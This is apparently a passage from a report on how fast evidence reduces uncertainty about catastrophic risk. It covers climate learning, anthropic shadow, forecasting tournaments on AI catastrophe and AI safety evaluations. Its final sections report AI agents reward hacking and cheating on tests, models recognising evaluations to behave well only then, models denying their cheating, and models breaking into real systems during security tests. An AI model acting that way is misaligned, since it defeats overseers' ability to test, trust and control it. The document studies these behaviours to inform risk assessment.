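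After a century without damage, the planner still gives the loss just under a 64 percent chance of arriving eventually. If the rate were 2 percent a decade, the low end of the range, that belief would have fallen only to 77 percent. Even so, the exposure is large in the first case, because if the loss is coming, it has a 57 percent chance of arriving during that century.

The optimal carbon price depends on the planner's belief and the size of the economy at risk. It falls as the planner becomes more optimistic and rises as the economy grows, because a richer world has more to lose. Growth has the larger effect for a long time, so if no damage appears, the price keeps rising for nearly 200 years before it starts to fall. After the first 100 years, it differs by only 13 percent from the price in a comparison case where damage is moderate and certain.

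The long rise depends on assumed growth as well as slow learning, so it does not mean that a precaution should always tighten during quiet years. But the planner learns correctly from every quiet decade, and at a fairly generous rate, and still has no reason to relax the precaution for several generations.

### When the danger grows

Gerlagh and Liski also considered the case where the loss can occur only above some temperature, such as 1 or 2 °C of warming. Below that threshold the planner learns nothing from the absence of damage, because both hypotheses predict no damage there. The carbon price then rises faster than the economy as the threshold approaches. Warming from a given emission peaks 60 to 70 years later, so the planner may not start learning until decades after the emissions that carried the planet past the threshold.

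Any technology that becomes more powerful over time presents the same difficulty. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that when the hazard rate varies, the chance of surviving a period depends only on the average rate over that period. A clean record therefore bounds the past average, which may be very different from the present rate.

Suppose that in the dangerous world, the hazard is 0.01 percent in the first year and doubles every year. After ten quiet years, the probability of the dangerous world has fallen only from 10 to 9.1 percent. The hazard in the eleventh year is 10.2 percent, about as much as in the previous ten years combined. The overall chance of a catastrophe in the coming year has therefore risen from 0.001 percent to about 0.9 percent, even though the learner is slightly more confident that her world is safe.

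Software engineers face a milder version of this problem whenever they repair a program. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault might be. The only way they see to regain confidence is to run the repaired program for a long time. AI developers also replace their systems with more capable ones, often within months, and experience with an old model may be a poor guide to the new one.

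For a quantity that people can measure, an exact formula gives the limit that drift puts on certainty. Suppose the true value moves by a random step each year, with variance q, and the learner gets one reading a year, with noise variance r. If her variance just after a reading is P, drift raises it to P + q by the next year, and the next reading lowers it again. In the long run the two effects balance, so that

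1/P = 1/(P + q) + 1/r

and solving for P gives

P = (−q + √(q² + 4qr)) / 2

In the earlier normal example, the noise had a standard deviation of 2, so r is 4. The next table shows where the learner's uncertainty settles for different amounts of drift.

| Standard deviation of yearly drift | Long-run standard deviation of the estimate | Readings of a fixed quantity that would give the same precision |
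|---|---|---|
| 0 | falls towards 0 | – |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 20.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.6 |

Without drift, a thousand readings would bring the standard deviation down to about 0.06. With a drift of only 0.1 a year, it settles at 0.44, however long the learner watches. Old readings describe a value that has since moved, so the information they lose offsets what new readings add. Better instruments also help less than they would for a fixed quantity. When drift is slow, P is close to √(qr), so halving the long-run standard deviation requires cutting the standard deviation of the noise to about a quarter.

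A similar balance arises for a catastrophe that gives no readings. Suppose a safe technology has a chance s each year of becoming dangerous, perhaps because developers release a more capable version, and that a dangerous one stays dangerous. Each year without a catastrophe lowers the probability that the technology is dangerous, but the chance of a switch raises it. The two effects cancel when that probability equals s/h, where h is the annual chance that a dangerous technology causes the catastrophe.

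If s is 1 percent a year and h is 5 percent, the balance is at 20 percent, and someone who starts at 10 percent should grow more worried as the quiet years pass. If s is 0.1 percent, the balance is at 2 percent, and quiet years are reassuring only down to that level. Whether a clean record should reassure people depends on how fast the technology is changing compared with how fast its dangers come to light.

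### Can survivors learn from having survived?

Some philosophers and scientists object that survival can't count as an ordinary observation, because nobody could have observed the alternative.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) develops this objection for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and enormous volcanic eruptions. In its simplest example, a disaster has a 50 percent chance of happening in a million years, and humans have a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Among 200 planets with these odds, we would expect 100 to escape the disaster and people to survive on ten of the other 100. Only ten of the 110 inhabited planets, or 9 percent, would have the disaster in their geological record. People who took that 9 percent as the true probability of the disaster would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

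The error grows as the disaster becomes deadlier. If nobody could survive a certain kind of disaster, no inhabited planet would have one in its past, however common such disasters were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in historical estimates of events that would certainly have wiped them out. Tegmark and Bostrom had already argued in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) that Earth's long survival does not show that planet-destroying events are rare. They used the ages of planets instead, and calculated with 99.9 percent confidence that such events strike at most once in a billion years.

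Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this reasoning leaves out half of the evidence. He accepts that, given survival, the record makes disasters look rarer than they are. But survival is itself evidence that disasters are rare, and he argues that the two effects cancel.

The 2010 example shows how the cancellation works. It compares the hypothesis of a 50 percent chance of disaster with that of a 5 percent chance, supposing that people find no disaster in the record.

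- The chance that anyone is alive is 55 percent if disasters are common and 95.5 percent if they are rare. Survival therefore favours the rare hypothesis by a ratio of 1.74.
- Given survival, a clean record has a probability of 91 percent if disasters are common and 99.5 percent if they are rare. This favours the rare hypothesis by only 1.09.

Multiplying the ratios gives 1.9, regardless of how deadly the disaster is. An observer watching safely from another planet would get the same number, since 95 percent divided by 50 percent is 1.9.

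The disagreement is therefore about whether people may count their own existence as evidence. Thomas argues that a Bayesian should use all the evidence she has, whether or not she could easily have had other evidence. This is hard to fault as an application of Bayes' rule, but it doesn't settle how to assign a probability to one's own existence.

A popular method is to reason as if one were a random member of some group of observers. Commenters on *SSA rejects anthropic shadow too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noticed that the answer can then depend on the group. Suppose a hundred equally populated planets go through a dangerous period, which destroys 99 of them under one hypothesis and 10 under the other. Each surviving planet has as many people after the period as before it. If the group includes everyone who lives before or after the period, a random member has a 1 percent chance of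 living after it under the first hypothesis and a 47 percent chance under the second. Finding herself there is strong evidence for the safer hypothesis. If the group includes only people who live after the period, the chance is 100 percent under both hypotheses and she learns nothing. The post's author called the narrow group an odd choice, since its members would still learn from surviving later dangers.

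Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated how much selection could distort their bounds on the extinction rate. In their basic model, humans gain the ability to study their past through a chance development that could come early or late. Even if that development is normally very slow, the bounds change by less than a factor of two. If extinction rates were high, the few who survived to study the past would mostly have developed early and would see a short history. A long history is therefore still informative, unless the development takes a fixed, long time, which they consider implausible.

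The dispute has a limited effect on estimates for AI, because there are so few years of survival to learn from. In the example at the start of this section, ten quiet years lower the probability of danger from 10 to 6.3 percent, while someone who learned nothing from survival would stay at 10 percent.

### Near misses and precursors

Learning can be much faster if the catastrophe has precursors, smaller events that are common in a dangerous world and rare in a safe one. Suppose the dangerous world averages two serious malfunctions a year, each with a 1 in 40 chance of becoming a catastrophe, which produces the 5 percent annual hazard. In the safe world, such malfunctions happen about once every five years and never become catastrophes.

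Sixteen months without a malfunction then lower the probability of danger from 10 percent to 1 percent, whereas the same change took 48 years when survival was the only evidence. In the dangerous world, the risk of catastrophe is about 6 percent over those sixteen months, compared with 91 percent over the 48 years. A single malfunction multiplies the odds of danger by ten, which raises the probability from 10 to 53 percent.

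The example assumes that the learner knows how precursors relate to the catastrophe. A near miss is evidence both that a danger arose and that something stopped it. If the learner does not know how reliable that protection is, considerable doubt remains about whether it will work next time, even after many near misses. With a uniform prior on its reliability, there is still a 1 in 12 chance after ten near misses that the next danger will not be stopped.

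Investigating the causes can reduce this doubt. One commenter on the LessWrong post gives the example of narrow escapes from nuclear war. A closer look might show that they were less narrow than they seemed, because officers tend to refuse to launch or because more safeguards existed than the public knew about. If it showed that only luck had prevented war, the escapes would be alarming.

Another approach is to extrapolate from small events to large ones. Ćirković and colleagues suggest doing this with asteroid craters and comparing the result with craters elsewhere in the solar system. People survive small impacts, so these are not missing from the record because of selection effects. But extrapolation needs a regular relationship between the two, and Littlewood and Strigini explain why software often lacks one. A program tends to fail on a particular, non-obvious combination of events rather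 than because a measurable stress has become too great. An AI system's minor failures might therefore reveal little about its worst ones, unless both have the same cause.

### Sixty years without an AI catastrophe

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argues that the absence of danger signs should already have made Bayesians more sceptical of a catastrophe in the near future. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, which would design better ones still. El Louadi writes that sixty years later, nobody has observed sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness, or misalignment that is both lethal and intractable.

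Anyone who thought these things could have happened by now is right to lower their estimate of the danger, but counting all sixty years greatly overstates how far it should fall. For most of that time no computer was capable of what Good described, so the hazard was close to zero even in the dangerous world. If the hazard had been 5 percent a year for all sixty years, a 10 percent probability of danger would have fallen to about 0.6 percent. If it had been 5 percent only in the last three years, from the end of 2022, the probability would have fallen to 8.7 percent. By the rule of three, three years without a catastrophe are enough to reject only hazard rates that average at least one catastrophe a year.

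El Louadi's better argument is that the conditions for a catastrophe are missing, as well as the catastrophe itself. The strength of this evidence depends on when someone who believes in the danger would have expected these precursors to appear. One of his main targets is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast superhuman AI by about 2027. The absence of superhuman AI in November 2025 is almost as probable if they are right as if they are wrong, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

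Some of his supporting evidence is also weak. He reports that yearly gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. He reads this as diminishing returns, but gains on any exam must shrink as scores approach 100 percent. He also says measured rates of catastrophic failure have fallen by orders of magnitude each year, but cites no source.

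El Louadi concedes that data up to 2025 do not rule out a later acceleration, and the events of 2026 have weakened his premises. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. People still direct that work, so it is not the self-sustaining process Good had in mind, but it is much closer to it than anything El Louadi describes. Anthropic, one of those laboratories, disclosed in 2026 that its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, behaviour that it judged misaligned. Neither development is a catastrophe or proof that one is coming. But anyone who lowered the estimate in 2025 because such signs were absent must now treat their partial arrival as a reason to raise it.

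## How fast forecasters change their minds about AI catastrophe

Researchers have no past AI catastrophes to study, so they have instead measured how far well-informed people revise their estimates of the risk over weeks, months or years. These studies track belief, which is an imperfect proxy for knowledge. They also define catastrophe differently, so their percentages often aren't directly comparable.

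### Months of argument

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually accurate forecasting records, and specialists in various threats to humanity. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 percent of the world's people within five years, as Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The latest date in the tournament's questions was 2100.

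*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the median AI expert gave AI a 12 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13 and 0.38 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views.

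Some critics thought that the two sides had not engaged for long enough, or that the superforecasters had never heard the case for concern from people who could make it well. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the participants read, wrote out their reasoning and argued in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. A catastrophe now meant that, by 2100, AI had caused either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or world output was below $1 trillion a year.

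Over eight weeks of debate, the concerned group's median probability of AI catastrophe fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. These shifts multiplied the median odds by 0.75 and 1.2 respectively, whereas moving someone from 0.12 to 20 percent would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200. The debate did not cause all of the change. GPT-4 had just appeared, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain why they still disagreed.

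Individual forecasts changed more than the medians show. Fifteen of the 22 participants changed their forecasts for reasons other than correcting a typing error, but among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them. People in the AI debate are not unusually stubborn. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scientists who had worked with their opponents in other fields and found that only about 34 percent reported a clear change of belief, while 41 percent said it was complicated.

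People who are new to the subject change their estimates more. In March 2026, about 180 people attended a Harvard event on a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the answers that 89 of them gave before and after. The question set no deadline and asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. In about an hour, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Among people who had heard only a little about the topic beforehand, 60 percent raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight kept their estimates the same and two lowered them.

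The audience was self-selected, and Soares was the speaker and a co-author of both the book and the study, so the size of the shift means little. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with the talk. But the pattern fits the idea that arguments mainly inform people who haven't heard them before. The participants in the 2023 study knew the main arguments by the end, and many knew them at the start. Their small changes of opinion are better evidence that they had little left to learn from existing arguments than that people will learn little from future events.

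### What the answer to a question is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the participants how future events would change their minds. Together they looked for crux questions, which would resolve by 2030 and shift beliefs about catastrophe by 2100 as much as possible. For each candidate event, a participant gave the probability c that it would happen and the probability p₁ of catastrophe if it did. The researchers then worked out p₀, the probability of catastrophe if it did not happen. Since today's belief p has to equal the expected future belief,

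p = c × p₁ + (1 − c) × p₀

Their value-of-information measure corresponds to the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty that is zero when someone is certain and largest at 50 percent:

value = H(p) − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)]

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). Dividing the value by H(p) compares the question with a perfect oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. This puts a sceptic, who has little uncertainty to remove, on the same scale as someone who is very unsure.

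In the report's example, a concerned participant starts with a 25 percent estimate of AI catastrophe and considers an event that has a 20 percent chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate drops to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, her estimate rises to 29.7 percent. The drop corresponds to a substantial likelihood ratio of about 5 in favour of safety, but there is an 80 percent chance that her estimate moves by less than five points. Averaged over both outcomes, learning whether the event happens removes about 5 percent of her uncertainty.

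Rosenberg and colleagues made this question up, so later events can't answer it. They chose the numbers to show what a typical participant's most informative question was worth, which was 5.3 percent of the oracle's value for the median concerned participant and 9.5 percent for the median sceptic. The next table gives some of the real questions, with group medians. Before considering any of them, the concerned group's median probability of AI catastrophe was 25 percent and the sceptics' was 0.1 percent.

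| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: catastrophe if it happens | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: catastrophe if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
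| Most careful experts accept a theoretical solution for keeping AI's goals in line with people's | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |

Some of these events would change the sceptics' odds by a factor of ten or more, but the sceptics consider them very unlikely. They have to if their beliefs are consistent, because someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1 percent can't give more than a 10 percent chance to ever putting it above 1 percent. Otherwise, her expected future probability would exceed her present one. This limits how much a confident person can expect to change her mind, but she may change it more than that if she is wrong.

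Several popular indicators were nearly worthless. The median member of each group would gain nothing from learning whether US economic growth averages 4 percent or whether the government requires tests before AI systems are released. But participants spent only ten minutes on most of these questions, and some were poorly worded.

The most informative question for each group was whether people it trusted would change their minds. This suggests that participants expected to learn from evidence they could not yet name. If respected researchers halve their estimates by 2030, something must have persuaded them. A list of specific events therefore probably understates how much people expect to learn by 2030.

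### Why the best shared question closes so little of the gap

The last question in the table did the most to bring the two sides together. The question is whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will conclude by 31 December 2030 that leading models have all three abilities outside the laboratory. A "no" can't come for another four years, though a "yes" could come sooner.

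Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the question's effect with the pair of opponents for whom that effect was the median. The sceptic gave catastrophe a 0.2 percent chance, and the concerned participant gave it 22.9 percent. The sceptic's estimate would barely move after either answer. The concerned participant's would rise to 30.5 percent after a "yes" and fall to 19.4 percent after a "no", so a "yes" would widen their disagreement.

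The sceptic put the chance of a "yes" at 15 percent, and the concerned participant put it at 31.5 percent. The researchers combined these into 22 percent. With a 22 percent chance of a "yes", the expected gap shrinks from 22.7 points to between 21 and 22, or by about 5 percent.

All of this expected convergence comes from the pair's disagreement about what METR will find. If the chance of a "yes" is 31.5 percent, as the concerned participant believes, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because her expected future belief equals her present one and the sceptic's hardly changes. If the chance is 15 percent, as the sceptic believes, the expected gap shrinks to about 21 points. If the two had agreed on the chance of a "yes", the answer could not have narrowed the gap on average.

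So the 5 percent figure is weak evidence of how fast anyone will learn, because two people could both learn a great deal from a result and still expect to disagree just as much afterwards. The value of each person's own best question is a better guide to the speed of learning. That value was also modest, at 5 to 10 percent of the value of complete knowledge for the median participant.

Learning the answers to several questions would help more, but nobody knows how much, because the participants did not say how they would react to combinations. If ten questions each removed 5 percent of the uncertainty on their own, and their answers were independent given the outcome, together they would remove at most half of it. Real answers would overlap, since an AI that can evade shutdown is also more likely to be able to write and deploy its own software.

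### Can better questions speed this up?

In a related project, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for more informative questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each interviewee named plausible events that would change their estimate of the chance of catastrophe, defined as the human population falling below 5,000 before 2100 with AI as a proximate cause. They then named further events that would matter if the first ones happened, which produced a branching tree.

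The interviews led to 75 questions. Eight superforecasters judged how informative these were and compared some of them with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, they rated the new ones nine times as informative, on average, as the popular ones. Choosing better questions clearly helps, although a panel of eight is too small to measure the improvement precisely.

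The best question, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective, was only about 6 percent as valuable as an oracle. Among the questions described in detail that resolve by 2030, the best was 3.6 percent as valuable. That question was whether AI systems would do things like freeze the assets or block the votes of a sizeable share of a country's people. The best website question was 0.3 percent as valuable.

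Both leading questions are about serious harm. If these forecasters are right about what would change their minds, much of the available learning would come only after AI had hurt many people, which is close to the problem of learning by survival. The experts in the study were more interested in questions about AI's abilities and whether its goals match people's. Those questions could give earlier warning, but the superforecasters expected to learn less from them.

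### Learning whom to trust

An outsider who can't judge the arguments could see which forecasters have been right so far and adopt their view of the long-run risk. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the results. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

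| Measure of AI progress | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio favouring the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (broad multiple-choice exam) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress, but that greatly overstates the evidence because the results are not independent. They all reflect the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models, so the true ratio may be only a few to one.

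The experts did worse on climate technology, where progress was slower than expected. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes, compared with median forecasts of 600,000 from the experts and 320,000 from the superforecasters. The experts may have expected faster technological change in general, which was right for AI but wrong for clean energy. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

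Forecasters' short-run accuracy was also nearly uncorrelated with their views of long-run risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. An outsider who sided with the more accurate forecasters would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether to worry.

This result is disappointing for anyone hoping to learn quickly, but it is not conclusive. The resolved questions covered weapons and energy as well as AI, and skill at forecasting hydrogen prices may not carry over to forecasting AI catastrophe. The scores were also too similar to show whose forecasts to trust. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group in the tournament from the least accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than assuming nothing would change.

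More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning roughly AI as capable as people in every area. The experts gave this a 9 percent chance and the superforecasters 1 percent. A "yes" would therefore favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. Even a "yes" would be evidence about who understands the pace of AI, and a forecaster who is right about that can still be wrong about the danger. In the 2023 study, the sceptics and the concerned group gave AI almost the same chance, 90 and 88 percent, of outperforming people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100.

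### How much would the pace of progress reveal?

Since 2025 the institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute can ask the same people the same question again, so LEAP measures changes in belief more directly than separate surveys do.

The first repeated question was about AI's impact on society by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts and closed about half the gap between them, so opinions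 can converge when events rather than arguments drive them. But a large impact can be good or bad, so this doesn't show that the two groups also came to agree more about the danger from AI.

In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two rates of AI progress up to 2030.

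| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The world will know by about the end of 2030 which of these scenarios was closer, so the answers can be used to estimate how much that knowledge would change the experts' minds. The calculation also needs the probability of each scenario. *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the panel's first results, gives the average expert's figures as 23 percent for rapid progress and 28 percent for slow, which leaves 49 percent for something in between. If the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is 5 percent in the middle case, the overall estimate is

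0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × 5% + 0.23 × 10% = 5.3%

Learning that progress was rapid would almost double this estimate, and learning that it was slow would cut it by more than 60 percent. The average change over the three cases is about 2 percentage points. On the value-of-information measure, knowing the pace would remove about 4 percent of the uncertainty about whether a catastrophe will happen. The figure assumed for the middle case matters little, since anything between 2 and 10 percent gives a reduction of roughly 4 to 8 percent.

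The weights are less reliable. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the panel predicted what share of its members would eventually choose each scenario, and the institute reported these shares as probabilities. The two can differ a lot, since someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid. The weights are also averages from 2025, while the risk estimates are medians from 2026. If experts now gave rapid progress 50 percent and slow progress 10 percent, the overall estimate would be 7.2 percent, and learning that progress was rapid would raise it by less than 3 points.

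With either set of weights, the pace of AI progress is about as informative as the best crux questions, and learning it would leave most of the uncertainty. An expert who knew that progress had been rapid would still put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, and would be unsure what such powerful systems would do and how well people would respond.

The estimates also allow a rough comparison across four years. In 2022 the median AI expert in the tournament gave a 12 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2100, defined in almost the same way. In 2026 the LEAP experts gave 10 percent, even assuming rapid progress. The two panels contain different people, and the difference between panels could easily be larger than any change over time, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

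### Does slow belief change mean slow learning?

Persistent disagreement is weak support for the claim that evidence about AI risk accumulates slowly, though people sometimes draw that conclusion from these studies. Disagreement and uncertainty are different things. Suppose half of a group gives catastrophe a 0.12 percent chance and the other half gives it 20 percent, for an average of about 10 percent. If uncertainty is measured by p(1 − p), disagreement between the halves accounts for only 11 percent of the total, and the other 89 percent is the individuals' own uncertainty. The group could therefore come to agree on 10 percent without learning much about whether the catastrophe will happen.

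Disagreement plays a larger role in other AI forecasts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that, across all of the panel's questions, about half of the total variation came from differences between experts and about half from uncertainty within each expert's own forecast. Persuading the experts to agree would therefore still leave about half of the variation.

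The disagreement doesn't necessarily show that forecasters fail to update as Bayesians should, because two perfect Bayesians with different priors could talk for months and remain far apart. A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann rules out disagreement between rational Bayesians only if they start with the same prior and have common knowledge of one another's conclusions and rationality. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice, and it plainly fails here. The sceptics in the 2023 study started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after more intelligent ones arrived.

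The forecasts themselves give better evidence of imperfect updating. When the concerned group spent about ten minutes on the question about two deadly AI events, its median estimate of catastrophe if they happened was 37 percent, up from a starting point of 25. When it spent about an hour on a more carefully worded version, the median was 17 percent. A measure that can change direction with wording and effort is too noisy to detect small amounts of learning. This inconsistency also casts some doubt on the crux values, which depend on people knowing how they would react to events that have not happened. Once the questions resolve in 2030, researchers can check whether participants change their minds as they said they would.

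Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, raises a different objection, that a single probability hides how much the person giving it doesn't know. He divides that person's assessment into three parts that add up to one: evidence for catastrophe (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I). He calls C the Belief in catastrophe and C + I its Plausibility, and calculates the probability of catastrophe as C / (C + N).

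An estimate of 25 percent could then come from C = 0.25 and N = 0.75, which leaves no ignorance and gives catastrophe a Plausibility of 25 percent. It could also come from C = 0.001 and N = 0.003, which leaves ignorance of 0.996 and gives catastrophe a Plausibility of 99.7 percent. The 2023 sceptics and concerned participants could have had the same Belief in catastrophe and differed only in how much evidence they saw against it.

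If Lohn is right, someone can learn a great deal without changing her probability. Suppose her evidence grows from C = 0.001 and N = 0.003 to C = 0.2 and N = 0.6. Her probability stays at 25 percent, but her ignorance falls from 99.6 to 20 percent. This learning would not show up in a study that recorded only her probability.

His alternative also has problems, several of which he acknowledges. The standard rules for combining experts can give very different results. If two experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe, their combined Belief is 32 percent when the remainder counts as ignorance, but only 3 or 4 percent when it counts as evidence against. People may also find their ignorance no easier to quantify than the risk, and a range from 0.1 to 99.7 percent is little help to a government choosing a policy.

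Bayesians can also use probability to describe the difference that concerns Lohn, which is how firmly people hold an estimate. Two people may both say 25 percent, but one would move to 60 percent after a bad test result and the other only to 27. These conditional forecasts show how firmly each holds the estimate. Lohn would reply that probability models often impose more structure than the evidence justifies, which is a fair objection for a risk this poorly understood. Even so, conditional forecasts measure learning speed better than changes in the headline number do. By that measure, the 2023 participants expected even their best questions to remove only 5 to 10 percent of their uncertainty by 2030, though they may learn more from evidence that nobody had thought to ask about.

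## What tests and incidents reveal about AI risk, and how soon

By December 2026, people had much more evidence than the forecasters in the 2023 study did. AI models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests, evaluators were publishing how often different models cheat, and two new models had taken over a simulated company network that experts had built to resist attack.

To see how far such evidence should move an estimate, suppose someone starts with a 10 percent probability that the world is dangerous, meaning that AI kills at least 10 percent of people by 2100. The chances in the next table are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

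| Evidence | Chance in a dangerous world | Chance in a safe world | Likelihood ratio | 10 percent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading model behaves well in standard safety tests | 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 9.5% |
| A model passes a very hard hacking test | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 13% |
| An agent harms outsiders while pursuing its assigned task | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Developers catch a deployed model hiding goals of its own | 30% | 3% | 10 | 53% |
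| Governments quickly contain a serious AI incident | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 4% |

Good test results, impressive abilities and limited incidents barely change the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe, because most worlds where AI is safe would contain them too. Discovering that an AI system has hidden goals would change the estimate a great deal, but developers might not find them in time. Nobody can learn whether governments would contain a serious incident until one happens.

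### Why AI could be quicker to study than the climate

AI researchers can run the same experiment thousands of times, while climate scientists have only one planet and must wait a year for each new year of data. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. With samples this large, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

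Researchers can also replay an event involving an AI model. After a real incident, Anthropic restarted its model from chosen points in the record and changed one piece of evidence at a time to see whether the model would act differently. By contrast, scientists can rerun the twentieth century with cleaner air only in a climate model.

A third advantage is that researchers can create the flaw they want to study. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports an Anthropic finding from August that models which learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Researchers can also put flaws in the test instead of the model. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, planted detectable loopholes in programming tasks because human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheats. Experiments with known flaws help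 estimate how often a flawed system shows a given sign, which is one of the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio. However, an artificial flaw may not look like one that develops by accident.

New models also appear every few months, so evaluators can soon repeat a test on a system's successor.

### When the model recognises the test

Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would also behave well whenever it noticed it was being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

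Clean tests are much weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model might recognise them and behave well. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous model would misbehave in 20 percent of tests and a safe one never would. Twenty clean tests are then about 87 times as likely with a safe model as with a dangerous one, which lowers a 10 percent probability that the model is dangerous to about 0.1 percent. But if there is an even chance that a dangerous model can recognise every test and behave well throughout, the same result is only about twice as likely with a safe model, and the probability falls to 5.3 percent. Another thousand clean tests would hardly lower it further, because a model that recognises every test would pass those too.

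Models do not always guess a test's purpose correctly. Forkast reports that in one assessment by the testing organisation Apollo Research, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game the test but was completely wrong about its purpose in about 70 percent of the samples. Such mistakes preserve some of a test's value, though a more capable model might make fewer of them.

Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable check. When the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI, questioned models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not consistently admit to the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time.

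### From one generation to the next

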